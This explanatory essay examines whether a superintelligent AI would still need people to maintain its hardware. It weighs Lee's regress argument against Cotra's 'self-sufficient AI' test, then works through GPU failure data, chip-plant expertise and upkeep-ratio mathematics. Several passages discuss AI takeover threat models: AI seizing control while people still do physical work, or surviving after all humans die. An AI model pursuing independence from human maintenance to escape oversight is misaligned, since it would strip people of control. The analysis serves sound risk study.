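# Would a superintelligent machine still need people to maintain it? The infinite-regress argument about robots that repair robots

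## The argument and its origin

According to the infinite-regress argument about robot repair, artificial intelligence (AI) will continue to need people to keep its machines running, however capable it becomes. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the argument in August 2014 on the news site Vox, as one of five reasons not to fear that computers will destroy the human race. Computers depend on people for energy, raw materials and repairs. Lee conceded that robots could in principle take over this work. But he argued that robots able to maintain all the world's machines would be enormously complicated, so they would need other robots to maintain them, and those robots would need still others.

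Lee wrote partly in reply to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whom Vox had interviewed that same month. In *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all*, Matthews (2014) set out Bostrom's argument that AI will at some point surpass human intelligence and become able to improve itself, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The resulting machines would probably act on their own goals rather than remain tools, and those goals might leave no room for people.

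Bostrom calls such a machine a superintelligence. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch uses the working definition of an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. The definition covers only thinking, so a machine could meet it and still have no means of changing a blown fuse. Lee's argument starts from this gap between thinking and physical action.

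*Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014), a summary of the Vox piece in the trade magazine Electronic Design, lists all five of Lee's reasons. The first is that intelligence takes more than computing power. Lee argued that a brilliant English speaker locked in a room full of books about Chinese would never become fluent, because most of what it takes to solve hard problems isn't written down. The second is that machines depend on people for upkeep. Third, he doubted that anyone could copy a human brain in software, since small errors in modelling each neuron would grow as they do in weather forecasts. Fourth, he argued that power comes more from relationships than from intelligence, and that a plan to take over the world would need thousands of willing people. Fifth, he argued that once intelligence is abundant, it will lose value compared with land, energy and minerals.

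These reasons are largely independent, so Lee could be wrong about robots and still right that a clever computer would struggle to recruit accomplices. The reasons about unwritten knowledge and upkeep do overlap, because much of what a repair technician knows is unwritten.

The worry about who would repair the repair machines is much older than Vox. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living alone in underground rooms, where a single Machine supplies their air, food, music and beds, and a Mending Apparatus keeps the Machine in order. Then the music develops gasping sighs, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and one day the beds fail to appear. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which at last admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. They accept this and agree to wait until it recovers. Forster's chain has only two links, the Machine and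 its Mending Apparatus, and everything collapses because nobody repairs the second.

Kuno, the rebel in Forster's story, gives a darker reason why the Machine keeps people at all, saying that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". Samuel Butler had taken a more optimistic view of the same dependence in his essay *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863). *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of 150 years of writing about evolving machines, credits Butler with suggesting that machines would probably take good care of people, at least while they relied on people for maintenance and reproduction.

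### The argument step by step

*Maintenance*, in this argument, means everything that keeps machines working: power, supplies, inspection, repair and the making of replacements. Lee used the idea this broadly when he wrote of robots "building, fixing, and supplying" the world's machines. The broad definition matters because a robot that swaps failed disks in a data centre does only part of the maintenance. The data centre still stops when the spare disks run out, unless other machines make and deliver more.

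An *infinite regress* is a chain in which each step needs another step of the same kind, without end. Some of these chains are harmless. Each generation of teachers trains the next, and this doesn't make teaching impossible, because the generations come one after another. A regress is a problem when all the steps have to be in place at once. If no robot could begin work until its repairer existed, and no repairer could begin until its own repairer existed, no robot would ever begin. Repair doesn't obviously require this, since a new robot works for a while before it breaks. Anyone who uses the regress to argue against self-maintaining machines therefore has to explain why this one is a problem.

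Lee's argument has seven premises, if one counts its two conclusions:

1. Machines need maintenance.
2. People now do that maintenance.
3. Only general-purpose robots, meaning robots that can do most of the physical tasks a person can do, could replace those people.
4. Such robots would be so complex that they would need further robots to maintain them, and those robots would need others in turn, without end.
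5. Life escapes this regress because it builds on the cell, which copies itself, and machines have nothing like the cell.
6. So, unless robotics or nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) brings a breakthrough, machines will go on depending on people.
7. So a machine that destroyed humanity would destroy itself.

Hardly anyone disputes that machines need upkeep and that people do most of it. Lee later wrote that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A reader of his newsletter, Understanding AI, quoted the line back to him.

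Premise 3 is loosely stated. The 2014 passage is about robots that could service "all the machines in the world", but a superintelligent machine wouldn't need most of those. It would need the AI production stack, meaning the mines, factories, chip plants, power stations, data centres and robots that make AI systems and keep them running. Maintaining that is a smaller job, though perhaps not as small as it sounds. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Clara Collier of *Asterisk* magazine interviewed Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Collier found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy, because every component has suppliers and those suppliers have suppliers. It also isn't clear that the robots must be general-purpose, since a large enough collection of specialised machines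 could in principle do all the same jobs.

Lee's conclusion is oddly mild given how strongly premises 4 to 6 state the regress. If robots really did need an endless supply of further robots, a machine economy without people would be impossible, but Lee claimed only that it was unlikely any time soon. He had to be that cautious because he recognized a counterexample. Living things build, feed and repair themselves with no outside technician, so the regress can't hold for every physical system. He argued that life can do this because evolution began with "a relatively simple, self-replicating building block for all life", which today's robots lack.

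That is one way for the chain to stop, but the argument works only if there is no other. If a group of complex robots could repair and rebuild one another, the group would not need people, even if no robot could copy itself alone and nothing in the group resembled a cell. Lee mentioned robots that tend "each other" but set the possibility aside as unlikely. Whether he was justified depends on what exactly is supposed to go on without end.

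### Three claims inside the regress

Lee's two sentences on this mix three claims: that robots might need ever more robots, that they might need ever more *kinds* of robot, and that each robot might have to be more complex than whatever it makes or repairs. The claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

In its plainest sense, Lee's "Still more robots would be needed to service them" means that the number of robots grows without limit. Robots break, other robots must spend time fixing them, and those robots break too. This shows that more robots are needed, but whether the number grows endlessly depends on how much robot working time it takes to keep one robot going, compared with the time that robot works. Complexity makes this worse, since a machine with more parts generally has more parts that can fail, and a bad enough robot would use more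 labour than it supplied. Finding out whether real robots are that bad requires data on their failure rates, repair times and service lives.

Lee seems to have come to treat this as a question of degree. By 2026 he was arguing from durability, repair costs, scale and unwritten know-how, and did not mention a regress. In his conversation with Cotra, he allowed that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week, by repairing or replacing them. He objected that it would need vastly more bodies. This is a serious objection about cost, but it doesn't show that only people could keep the machine running.

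One version of the argument holds that the kinds of robot must grow without limit, because a mining robot needs a different kind of robot to repair it, which needs another kind to repair it, and so on. This does not hold as a general rule, because the chain ends when a robot's repairer is of its own kind or a kind already in the chain. Doctors, for example, treat other doctors who fall ill, so medicine has never needed a separate profession of doctors' doctors.

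For machines, the loop would have to include manufacture as well as repair. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter on the history and prospects of self-replicating machines, describes a factory of thousands or millions of different machines in which no single machine copies itself but the whole set does. Butler raised the idea in his novel *Erewhon*, and the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse developed it into what he called a self-reproducing workshop. The test is how near any real set of machines comes to full *closure*, where closure is the share of its own parts, energy and instructions that a self-replicating system can supply without outside help. Even a set with only a few kinds of machine still needs outside help if it can't make its own computer chips. There is little evidence on how near real machines come, and the chapter notes that few of the recent attempts at self-reproducing machines,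 in hardware or software, have spread the work over many different members.

Lee called the robots "fantastically complex", which can be read as implying a general rule that a maker must be more complex than what it makes. A car plant, for example, is more complicated than a car, and a watchmaker is more complicated than a watch. If this rule always held, no robot could build its equal, and each generation of robots would be cruder than the one before. Maintaining their quality would require something cleverer at the top of the chain, and people could fill that role.

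The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem in the mid-twentieth century. He wanted machines that could carry out vastly complex tasks, and *The Next Evolution* recounts that he realised he could get them by designing a machine able to build another more complicated than itself. He then worked out a detailed design, with hundreds of thousands of parts, inside a mathematical model. The design is strong evidence that logic doesn't rule out such a machine, but much weaker evidence that a physical one could be built, because the parts in his model don't require mined materials.

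In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) compared the information needed for copying with the information a mind holds. They concluded that a replicator would probably need many orders of magnitude less memory and processing than an artificial intelligence. If so, a superintelligent machine would be trying to design something far simpler than itself. They also disputed the assumption, which they attributed to training in biology, that anything able to replicate must be at least as complex as a living cell. Both points count against premises 4 and 5 insofar as complexity means information. But the amount of information in a machine is a poor guide to the trouble a worn gearbox can cause, so Lee's intuition is harder to dismiss when it comes to mechanical wear.

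These claims are easy to confuse. Even if a machine can in principle build its equal, robots might wear out faster than they can build replacements, and so be unable to keep themselves going. Nor are a robot fleet's high repair costs evidence about whether machines can reproduce.

### What it would mean not to need people

Premise 6 is a forecast, so testing it requires some way to tell when it has failed. Cotra supplied a candidate at the start of 2026 in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. She wanted a milestone more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term she thinks is too vague to be worth arguing over. She proposed *self-sufficient AI*, a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. To qualify, the AI systems must be able to keep making more copies of themselves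 indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

The definition has two parts, survival and growth. To survive, the AI systems would have to counter decay continuously, as a living body does, by repairing and eventually replacing everything that sustains them. Cotra pictures swarms of robots maintaining the power supply, the chips and their buildings if the systems run on present hardware. To grow, the AI systems might begin by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. When those gains ran out, they would have to expand physically by mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centres and power stations. To sustain this growth for long, they would also have to find substitutes for whatever ran short and cope with any heat and pollution they caused. In the definition, "indefinitely" means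 until they reach hard physical limits.

Cotra's test is more demanding than Lee's regress, which concerns only survival. A fixed population of AI systems whose robots repaired and replaced one another for ten thousand years, without ever adding a chip, would not need people. Premise 4 would be false of that population, yet it would fail Cotra's test because it never grew. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that Lee was right about robots, but passing it would show that he was wrong, or at least that the breakthrough he thought unlikely had arrived. Cotra doesn't assume that the breakthrough would involve robots. She suggests that the AI systems might end up running inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would be more or less the cell that is missing according to premise 5.

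Cotra and Lee are closer on premise 7 than one might expect. Cotra writes that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person, or they would destroy themselves too. She doesn't find this very reassuring, since AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while people still did key physical work for them.

Her test depends on both what AI systems could do and what people have actually handed over to them. Suppose AI systems could run power stations through robots, but people still build and repair the stations themselves. If those people all died, the AI systems might not be able to build and deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid they run on, though Cotra allows that they might find a creative way around the problem.

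## What people do today to keep AI running

So far, people have mainly automated the work that software can do from inside a data centre. Software detects that a server has failed, often identifies the cause, and moves the job to another machine. A person then replaces the faulty part. This work also depends on many other people who run power stations, make chips and mine the materials for them. Records are good for the servers but poorer for the earlier stages of AI production, where most of the people seem to work.

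### Servers and accelerators

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic AI needs. Most are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A single accelerator is fairly reliable, but a big training run uses so many that something is nearly always broken. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, gives an example in which each link between a server and the network lasts five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so a cluster with 100,000 links should have its first failure after about 26 minutes. The GPUs in a training run usually work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all.

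The most quoted figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours (Borrill, *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). Meta's engineers have since published figures for a training job twice that size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, 78% of them due to hardware. Of the 678 interruptions classified, 155 came from the GPUs' memory and 122 from devices on the connections inside the server. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes.

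Newer chips don't seem to have lowered the failure rate much. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. That is about 0.6 failures a day per 1,000 GPUs, against about 0.5 interruptions in the Llama 3 run. The comparison is rough, because 17 failures is a small sample and the two companies didn't count quite the same things.

Many of these failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs where the share was 73%. When a restart doesn't help, software can move the job to a spare machine. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve for this. Software can also reduce the time lost to a failure. Salpekar and colleagues found that at 100,000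 GPUs a full restart took up to 10 minutes, leaving only 8 minutes of useful work between failures. They redesigned the training so that only the group of GPUs containing the fault had to restart, which raised the share of time spent on useful work from 44% to 80%.

Some faults need a technician to repair them by hand. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes how Google divides the work between software and technicians. Each machine has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace. When monitoring software spots a problem, it takes the machine offline and runs hours of stress tests. An AI model reads the results, picks out the component most likely to be at fault and prescribes a repair. For a suspect processor, a technician first unplugs it and plugs it back in, then replaces it, and then replaces the motherboard. The tests run again after each step. If the machine keeps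 failing, expert technicians take over the diagnosis.

In a live trial on machines with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, this model diagnosed 93.9% of cases automatically, compared with 83.1% for the hand-written rules it replaced. Average repair time fell by 18.3%. AI is taking over diagnosis quite fast, but people still do the physical repair.

Less of the remaining human work is physical than it may seem. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Many errors required an engineer to reset a GPU or reboot a server. One memory fault went on for 17 days because no monitoring system triggered a reset. A reset is usually just a command, which software can give as well as a person can.

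Meta's hardest faults also took more diagnosis than manual work. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, caused by chips that produced wrong numbers, to seven servers. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring values out of the model's two trillion had shot up. A superintelligent machine should be very good at such diagnosis, but without a robot it couldn't remove the faulty server from the rack.

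### How long the chips last

For Lee's argument, replacements matter more than interruptions, because a chip that works again after a restart doesn't need a factory. The newsletter writer Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that people often misread the Llama 3 figures as a 9% yearly failure rate for GPUs, although Meta was counting stopped jobs, not dead cards. Zeoli takes replacement figures from Delta, where operators replaced six cards in total, which is 0.36% a year for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82% for the newer H100. Six replacements is little evidence, and the H100 figure covers only 146 days.

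Other machines have failed more often. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran until 2019. Over nearly seven years, about 22% of them either dropped off their server's internal connection or had a memory error that the chip couldn't correct. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience with its AI clusters, where hardware failed at a rate of 2–5% a month and many failures needed repair by the vendor.

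At these rates, a data centre that nobody repairs would decline at very different speeds. The table shows the share of machines still working, assuming that every failure is permanent and failures occur at a constant rate.

| Assumed rate of loss | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a month, IBM's upper figure | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2% a month, IBM's lower figure | 78% | 30% | 9% |
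| 0.82% a year, Delta's H100 replacements | 99% | 96% | 92% |

The true figure is probably between those in the top and bottom rows. IBM's figures cover many kinds of hardware failure, some of which wouldn't be permanent. Delta's include only dead GPUs, in a building where people kept everything else working.

People also disagree about how long accelerators last. A widely repeated claim is that they last at most three years under heavy use. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces this claim to an anonymous Google architect, who apparently made it in a paid interview for investors. But Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 GPUs in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and according to Zeoli the reason wasn't that the chips had stopped working.

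Companies often retire chips for economic reasons. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains, newer chips do more computing per watt, so old ones can become uneconomical to run in a data centre with limited power. An AI system that only wanted to survive would have less reason to scrap a working chip. Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, puts the lifetime of GPUs at about five to seven years, but newer evidence suggests that many could last longer.

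### Cooling and the people in the building

Cooling caused only two of Meta's 678 interruptions, but people look after it all the time, and it matters a great deal to the chips. Titan's cabinets drew in cold air from below, and Goedecke notes that position made a difference even in the best-cooled part of each cabinet. After six years, more than 90% of the lowest GPUs there had survived, but only a little over 60% of the highest.

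*What it's like to work in one of America's data centers*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, follows an engineer on his rounds at a million-square-foot site in Ashburn, Virginia. He walks 30,000 steps a day, sniffing for burning equipment and feeling tubes for cracks. On the roof he inspects hundreds of condensers, which birds peck. Digital Realty, the site's owner, estimates that its data centres run 99.999% of the time, which allows about six minutes of outage a year. By comparison, Delta's GPU servers were each down for about seven minutes a day. The engineer's daily rounds are part of the reason the building is much more dependable than the computers.

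This work takes few people. The Ashburn site employs about 50 and has at most 120 on site at once, including security guards and customers' own staff. Skinner (2026) reports in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that large data centres typically employ from a few dozen to a few hundred people. Meta expects to need just over 300 to run the one it is building in El Paso, Texas, though construction will employ more than 4,000 at its peak. An AI population that wanted to grow would also have to replace the builders, who far outnumber the operating staff.

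The Journal's article puts the number of working data centres in the United States at roughly 2,700. At 50 to 300 employees each, they would have between 135,000 and 810,000 staff. CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* cites a projection of 697,000 permanent jobs, but the projection comes from an advocacy group formed by Meta, which has an interest in a large number. Many of these data centres also do work that has little to do with AI, so the people who look after AI data centres in the United States probably number in the hundreds of thousands at most.

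### Power and fibre

Most data centres get their electricity from a grid that people operate. Heninger stresses how many parts of a grid can break, and someone has to manufacture each replacement. People also maintain the optical fibre that connects data centres. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which alarms help control-centre staff locate a fault and field technicians then go out to mend the fibre or replace a module.

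A data centre with its own power supply would depend less on the grid. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models sites that use large batteries to keep running overnight. The batteries charge and discharge gently, and the model includes one complete replacement in year 13. In the more reliable designs, the batteries had lost only about 11% of their capacity by the time they were retired. So batteries needn't be the weak point for the first decade, as long as everything connected to them also keeps working.

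### Chip plants and the workers who vanish

When an accelerator fails permanently, only a chip plant can make another. Heninger calls the supply chain for advanced GPUs one of the most complicated ever created. Its steps are spread across the world, and each depends on a few key companies. A plant needs silicon wafers, very pure chemicals and lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto the wafers.

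In the *Asterisk* interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee guessed that chip plants had already automated most of their routine tasks. He thought they still need people because machines sometimes go wrong, perhaps in the middle of the night, and the person on shift has to know that particular machine. Much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which workers use but is not written down.

Lee illustrated the problem by imagining that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and the textbooks remain. Lee thought it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to get the plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan, where the leading chipmaker TSMC is based, know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

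The thought experiment separates knowledge from physical ability. The survivors have hands, and many are clever, but they would still struggle. If Lee is right, an AI with excellent robots could struggle in much the same way. Heninger makes a similar point, and adds that other organisations have found this kind of local expertise hard to copy.

Cotra had two replies. First, companies would already have trained AI systems to do the work, because automating skilled chip workers is profitable. They could use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Second, AI systems might become intelligent enough to learn the work themselves by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

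Lee doubted the profits would be so large. Replacing the staff of a chip plant would save their wages, but he wasn't sure the plant would produce chips much faster. Collier pointed out that American efforts to bring chipmaking home keep running into a shortage of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can easily supply. Lee accepted that building more plants would pay, but he suspected the main obstacle was moving Taiwanese expertise to a new place, another case of the tacit knowledge problem.

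Google's repair system offers some evidence for Cotra's first reply. Wen and colleagues trained their model partly on expert judgements about which parts were faulty, and partly on records of past repairs, including what technicians did and whether the machine then passed its tests. Nobody had to write down everything the technicians knew, because the repair records already contained some of it.

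The same project shows why the second reply might take time to come true. Collecting enough data to train a good model from scratch can take more than a year for a new type of machine. But a model already trained on earlier machines needed only a tenth as much data.

A chip plant is a harder case than a server. A technician can test a server repair in a few hours, but a wafer takes weeks to pass through a plant, so a mistake at an early step can stay hidden for a long time. The survivors in Lee's story would also have nobody to imitate. AI systems could avoid that problem by learning while the experts were still working, which makes Cotra's first reply the stronger of the two for the near future. But somebody would have to collect the data in time, at every important supplier as well as at TSMC.

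Collier doubted this would happen. Companies have an obvious reason to train AI for the most valuable steps in chipmaking, but much less reason to do so for thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would handle them, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from one broad body of training data. That answer depends on robots being able to cope with unfamiliar tasks.

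### Mines and transport

For the physical jobs furthest removed from the AI itself, location is as much of a difficulty as skill. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95–99% of many physical jobs and leave the rest to people. Even the last 1% can require a person on site. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machine can't do the work. He made the same point about logging and cable repair.

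A mine that automates 99% of its tasks may still need more than 1% of its staff, because the remaining tasks can come up at any hour and anywhere on the site. One worker also can't cover tasks in Chile and Taiwan on the same afternoon. Remote workers can make decisions, but they can't clear a jammed conveyor unless a machine nearby can do it for them.

### What would stop first if everyone vanished

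Electricity would almost certainly fail first. Supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment. Automatic controls do much of the balancing, but they can't deliver coal or clear every fault that shuts a power station down. How long a large grid would last unattended is guesswork, and would depend on the weather and the mix of power stations. Parts of it might fail within hours, while a hydroelectric dam serving a small area could run for much longer. Data centres would switch to backup batteries and then to generators, which would stop when their fuel ran out.

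Over the following weeks, only sites with their own power and no need for fuel deliveries would keep running. Their servers would fail one at a time, and software could route work around most of the failures. A fault in equipment that many servers share, such as a coolant pump or a transformer, would be more dangerous. A single leak that an engineer would have noticed on the morning round could shut down the whole site.

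Technicians can't easily visit a data centre in orbit, so its designers already have to consider how much of the maintenance needs people. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a station with no physical servicing, where software retires failed hardware and moves its work elsewhere. The paper finds this acceptable only while few parts are failing or going out of date. It proposes robots for routine repairs and possibly people for unusual cases, such as deformed connections, unexplained leaks and damaged robots.

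After some years, the number of working chips would limit the AI. Going by the table above, a site that kept its power and cooling might still have most of its accelerators after five years, or almost none. The AI could keep going on a fraction of them, since running a few copies of a model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. But without a working chip plant, that number could only fall. If the machines also had to learn chipmaking from textbooks, that would take decades, according to Lee, and most of the hardware probably wouldn't last that long.

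### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She gave no calculation, and Lee didn't object. The United States has well under a million data centre workers, so if she is anywhere near right, the great majority of these people work in other countries or earlier in the supply chain.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of people needed could fall. Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could one day sustain a sizeable AI civilisation with only thousands of people filling the remaining gaps. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, even in a society where an AI made every decision and directed them through cameras and earpieces, because the jobs are so many and so scattered.

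Cotra wants someone to replace these guesses with a detailed map of the AI production stack. It would show what people and machines each do at every stage, starting with questions like how automated TSMC's plants are now. She also wants a count of the people, machines and power stations needed to sustain millions of AI systems, and of the people who "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". She would then track how quickly the number of people needed shrinks.

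Any count of the people who keep AI running would depend on how far back along the supply chain it goes. A miner needs food, housing and a doctor, so a generous count would include some farmers, builders and nurses. Robots in the mine would need none of these people, but they would need spare parts, electricity and other robots to repair them. The number of people AI now depends on is therefore a poor guide to how many robots could replace them.

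## How many robots it takes to maintain robots

Suppose the machines that AI runs on need 1,000 robots to maintain them. Those robots break down too. If maintaining one robot takes a tenth of another robot's working time, the first 1,000 need 100 more, the 100 need ten, the ten need one, and that one needs a tenth of another's time. The chain never ends, as Lee argued, but the total is only about 1,111 robots.

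The tenth in this example is the *upkeep ratio*, written r. It is the robot working time needed to keep one robot running, repairs and replacement included, as a share of the time that robot works. If the other machines need R robots, the total is

R(1 + r + r² + r³ + ...) = R/(1 − r)

whenever r is below 1. The sum on the left is a geometric series, in which each term is r times the one before.

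The same answer follows without an endless chain. A fleet of N robots has to do R robots' worth of work on other machines and rN robots' worth on itself, so N = R + rN, which gives N = R/(1 − r).

| Upkeep ratio r | Robots needed in total | Share of the fleet's time spent on robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,111 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | 99% |
| 1 or more | no finite number | all of it, and still not enough |

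If r is 1 or more, Lee is right. Each robot needs at least as much maintenance work as it can do, so the fleet has no time left for the data centre, and adding robots doesn't help. But the regress argument fails if r is below 1, even if the robots are complicated and need a lot of repairs. At r = 0.9, the fleet would be extremely wasteful by human standards, but it could still maintain the data centre.

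The table also shows why bad robots could be very expensive but still possible. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.15 adds about 65 robots, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10,000.

### Working out an upkeep ratio

Suppose a robot works for 500 hours between failures. Each repair takes another robot ten hours, and making the spare parts takes 15 hours of robot labour, including the mining. Repairs therefore take 25 hours of labour for every 500 hours worked, or 0.05 hours per hour. If the robot wears out after 20,000 hours of work and building a new one takes 2,000 hours of robot labour, replacement adds 0.10. This makes r 0.15, so doing 1,000 robots' worth of other work takes a fleet of 1,176.

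These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest how unreliable or short-lived a robot would have to be for r to reach 1. Lee was willing to imagine robots that break down once a week. If this robot failed after every 168 hours of work, r would rise to about 0.25 and the fleet to about 1,330. It would have to fail roughly every 28 hours for r to reach 1. r would also reach 1 if the robot still ran 500 hours between failures but wore out after 2,100 hours, or about three months of continuous work.

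Most of r comes from the labour that goes into parts and replacements, which is easy to overlook. Counting only the ten hours of repair-bay work per failure would give an r of 0.02, less than a seventh of the true figure.

Prices offer a rough check on the cost of replacement. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of manual work a year. It would pay for itself in about five months, and replacing it every five years would add about 0.08 to r. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes a price of $30,000 and calculates a payback time of six weeks, which would add only about 0.02.

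Both figures depend on very capable robots. Davidson and Hadshar assume that each robot does the work of six people by working three times as many hours and getting twice as much done per hour. A robot that did the work of only one ordinary worker, worth about $40,000 a year, would take two and a half years to pay for itself. With a five-year life, replacement alone would then bring r to 0.5. Price is also an imperfect measure of hours of robot labour, because it includes profits and the use of existing factories. The five-year life is itself an assumption, which only measurements of real robots can confirm or correct.

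### Robots that repair each other

Identical robots can repair one another, as doctors treat other doctors, so the fleet doesn't need the hierarchy the series suggests, with 100 robots that fix the first 1,000, ten that fix the 100, and so on. All 1,111 can share the work, each spending about a tenth of its time repairing others. Similarly, the people in Forster's story might have been saved if they had had two Mending Apparatuses that could repair each other.

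A group of robots that repair each other must be large enough that they are unlikely to all be broken at once. Suppose each robot is out of action 5% of the time, and that breakdowns are independent. With two robots, the chance that both are broken at a given moment is one in 400, and neither can then fix the other. With ten, the chance that all are broken is about one in ten trillion.

That calculation assumes that the robots fail independently, which is doubtful. A faulty software update or a flood could stop all ten on the same day. A sensible designer would spread the fleet over several sites and stagger the updates. People take similar precautions with backup copies of data, and these precautions don't require an ever-growing number of robots.

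### Many kinds of machine

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, would do some of this work. They would make new gearboxes, for example, and robots would have to service the tools. A single ratio is no longer enough, because maintaining a robot now requires machine tools as well as robot time.

Economists have a method for such loops. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s to track what each industry uses from every other. As Binder recounts, in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The basic equation is

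x = Ax + d

Here d lists how much of each type of machine is wanted for outside work, and x lists how much must run in total. A is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the amount of type i that one unit of type j uses up. Ax therefore lists how much of each type the machines use up in maintaining one another.

Suppose there are two types, robots and machine tools, and one unit is a year's work by one machine. Keeping a robot going for a year uses up 0.1 of a robot and 0.2 of a machine tool. Keeping a machine tool going uses up 0.3 of a robot and 0.2 of a machine tool. So A = [[0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.2]], where each inner bracket is a row. If the data centres need 100 robots and no machine tools, d = (100, 0), and the chain runs like this:

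| Round | Robots | Machine tools |
|---|---|---|
| Outside work | 100 | 0 |
| Upkeep of the machines in the row above | 10 | 20 |
| Upkeep of those | 7 | 6 |
| Upkeep of those | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Upkeep of those | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| All later rounds together | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Total | 121.2 | 30.3 |

After the first few rounds, each round is about 0.4 times the size of the one before, and 0.4 is the largest eigenvalue of A. An eigenvalue is a number by which A scales some mix of machines without changing its proportions. For 0.4, the mix is equal numbers of robots and machine tools, since maintaining one of each uses up 0.4 of each. The largest eigenvalue takes the place of r, and the machines can meet any outside demand if it is below 1.

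Economists usually know this result as the Hawkins-Simon condition, after a 1949 paper by D. Hawkins and H. A. Simon. *Proofs of the Hawkins-Simon Conditions and Other Related Topics* (Giorgi, 2023) sets out several ways to prove it. One is to subtract A from the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and check that a series of determinants is positive. With two types of machine, there are two determinants to check. The first is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is positive because a robot's upkeep uses up less than one robot. The second is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66, which also accounts for what robots and machine tools need from each other. Giorgi proves that these determinants are all positive exactly when the largest eigenvalue of A is below 1.

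The second check can fail even when each type of machine uses up little of its own kind. Suppose each machine tool used up four robots a year instead of 0.3, with nothing else changed. Each robot would still use up only 0.1 of a robot a year, and each machine tool only 0.2 of a machine tool. But the second figure would be 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08, and no number of machines would be enough. Lee's regress could therefore arise from the links between types of machine, and checking one type at a time would miss it.

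Giorgi also proves that if the machines can produce some surplus of every type at once, they can meet any demand. So we could in principle learn from a fairly small group of machines whether a large one could maintain itself. But the proof treats A as fixed, and in practice A would change as good ores ran out or robots moved into harder jobs.

Adding a new kind of machine adds a row and a column to table A. The table stops growing once the kinds already in it can maintain every machine. Industry uses a huge number of different machines, but a lathe can make parts for a crane, a pump or another lathe.

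### The input only people can supply

A low upkeep ratio doesn't mean that the machines can do without people. HET Website's *The Closed Leontief System* calls an economy "self-replacing" if it makes all its own inputs. The same site's *The Open Leontief System* explains that in the open version of the model, labour comes from outside the industries that use it. Labour therefore doesn't appear in A.

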